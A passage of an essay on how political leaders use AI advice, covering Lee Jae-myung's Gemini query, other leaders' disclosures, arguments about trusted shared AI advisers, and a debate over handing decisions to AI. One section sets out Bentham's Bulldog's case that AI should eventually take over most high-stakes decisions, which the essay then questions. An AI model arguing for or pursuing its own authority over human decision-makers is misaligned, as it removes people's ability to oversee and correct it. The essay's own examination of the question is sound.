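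*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opponents soon posted Gemini answers of their own. According to *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether it was right to bring in the heads of such agencies. Gemini answered that this was uncommon and that in principle they do not attend. Lee's question was about whether the law allowed it, while the newspaper's was closer to whether he should do it. A president can have the legal power to do something unwise, so a correct answer to Lee's question would not have settled the dispute.

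Lee's office replied that he had checked facts about the law and had not asked a machine how to govern. His spokesman added that the president already believed the argument and had made it at a cabinet meeting on 13 October (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*). This is a good defence against the charge that AI was running the country. It also means that Gemini did not influence his decision and only added another endorsement, which is much like what Charles V's officials would have liked from the theologians.

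In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Joanna Bryson (2026), who studies AI and its regulation, answers a journalist's questions about the affair. She sees no simple way to tell whether a leader is using AI well, and thinks powerful people need a network of others who can hold them to account. She also warns that a chatbot may cite a source without having drawn its answer from it, so somebody has to check.

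Other leaders have disclosed less. President Trump said in September that he used AI but would not say how, according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). The article also reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. In November a photographer photographed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive". The government responded that Burnham writes most of his speeches himself, according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026).

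No leader in these cases reported that AI had persuaded them to give up a goal. Leaders might not admit it if it had, and their private conversations could be quite different. The public evidence resembles the older record, in which rulers mostly sought help with what they already wanted to do.

### Would trusted public answers be harder to ignore?

Shulman expects politicians to find it harder to excuse bad decisions once people can show that AI judgement is reliable. At present they can usually say that experts disagreed. He compares this to journalism, where a reporter who invents an interview gets fired, but one who reports selectively usually gets away with it because people don't agree on how much selectivity is acceptable. If everyone could ask the same trusted systems and see the same answer, ignoring that answer would look more like a clear violation, as inventing an interview does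 now.

He uses the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Local officials in Wuhan would have asked an AI about the first unexplained illnesses, and it would have advised them to warn national leaders. Keeping quiet after that would have put their careers at risk. In the United States, AI advisers would have told Trump that a faster vaccine was his best chance of re-election and shown him which delays to remove. Politicians who were afraid to fund a vaccine that might fail could have avoided blame by pointing to the AI's advice.

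These are plausible improvements, and protection from blame is a real advantage, since fear of public reaction delayed the Wolfenden Committee's reform for years. But in Shulman's examples, AI helps people achieve what they already want. Trump wanted both the vaccine and re-election. It would be a harder case if the vaccine had been likely to lose him the election.

Britain tried a form of public advice with its climate committee, but ministers rejected or sidestepped most of the recommendations. Shulman could reply that voters never trusted the committee as much as they would trust an AI with a proven record. That distinction is fair, but a record is easier to establish for forecasts than for moral judgements. People might still be unsure whether to believe an AI about the interests of animals or of people not yet born, even if it had been right about a hundred epidemics.

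Goldhaber extends the argument to cooperation between rivals. If every government had an adviser with reliable methods and knew the others were hearing similar advice, they might all see that a race to build superintelligence was dangerous and agree to stop. Voters might likewise discover that most people shared a worry they had kept to themselves. Shared advice addresses a problem that no single adviser could solve in 1949, when Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb needed Truman and Stalin to trust each other.

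A shared adviser would have helped only if Stalin had also believed it and had preferred a world without the weapon to one where only he had it. Goldhaber himself worries that advisers might entrench each user's existing beliefs, that outsiders might be unable to check whether the advice was wise, and that many groups would falsely advertise their AI as truthful. The first problem has already occurred on a small scale in South Korea, where a single model supplied arguments to both sides.

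Sceptics point out that better judgement is already available and that governments make little use of it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments identified people who predict political events more accurately than most experts, but few ministers consult them. One explanation is that accurate forecasts have less influence than confident and entertaining commentary. Another is that forecasts often do not address the decision a minister faces. AI would help with the second problem, because a minister could ask about the exact choice and then change the assumptions, but it would do little about the first. Governments might therefore adopt AI widely for drafting and analysis while ignoring it on large questions.

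### Should AI decide instead?

If rulers will ignore good moral advice, one response is to take the decision away from them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be more virtuous and intelligent than any politician, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He thinks keeping a human in charge with an AI adviser would waste much of this advantage, and compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also points out that people have already corrected the moral errors they minded correcting least. The remaining errors are likely to be the ones they would most resist fixing, so people are most likely to reject the advice that would be most valuable.

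He would require strong evidence, before any handover, that the AI has no hidden aims, that it is good at philosophy and keeps revising its views, and that it has already handled smaller decisions well, such as running a company. He accepts a period in which humans decide in consultation with AI. To stop anyone using the handover to seize power, governments could require models from rival companies to agree on a plan. An early handover should be reversible, and humans might keep control of the solar system while AI decides what to do with everything beyond it.

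The historical cases support Bentham's Bulldog's premise that rulers often refuse sound advice when it goes against their interests, but they give less support to his conclusion. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so anyone can see that the champion is better, but there is no comparable test for moral judgement. In the 1920s the people with the best credentials were recommending sterilisation, and Britain escaped that policy because MPs who knew less about heredity than the experts had the power to refuse. A veto held by the less expert party can therefore prevent a catastrophe in government, even if it would do harm every time in chess. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that an AI meeting his conditions would not have recommended sterilisation, but his argument would then depend mostly on whether people could tell that it met them.

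It is also unclear why rulers would agree to hand over power to an AI. A president who won't give up a policy on an AI's advice has even less reason to give up the presidency. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the transfer could happen gradually, as AI systems gained political rights or rival groups struck deals, each expecting the AI to favor its side. He also compares it to leaving the world to future generations, whose values will differ from ours, though people accept that without having any choice about dying.

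The idea of handing authority to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had both recently publicly supported keeping humans in charge.

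Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency could no more justify handing control to AI than it could justify autocracy. Axios, which had published the original story, stood by it. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Amodei and these rivals had a commercial interest in criticising each other.

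Amodei opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is close to the one between ends and means, since a car's passengers agree on where they want to go and that they want to arrive alive. But in his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. A government could describe distributing resources this way as a technical task too, as Virginia's officials described sterilisation as a finding about heredity.

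Rulers could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years finance and politics will be too complicated for any human to understand. A president could then still approve or reject each recommendation, but could not tell which ones were good.
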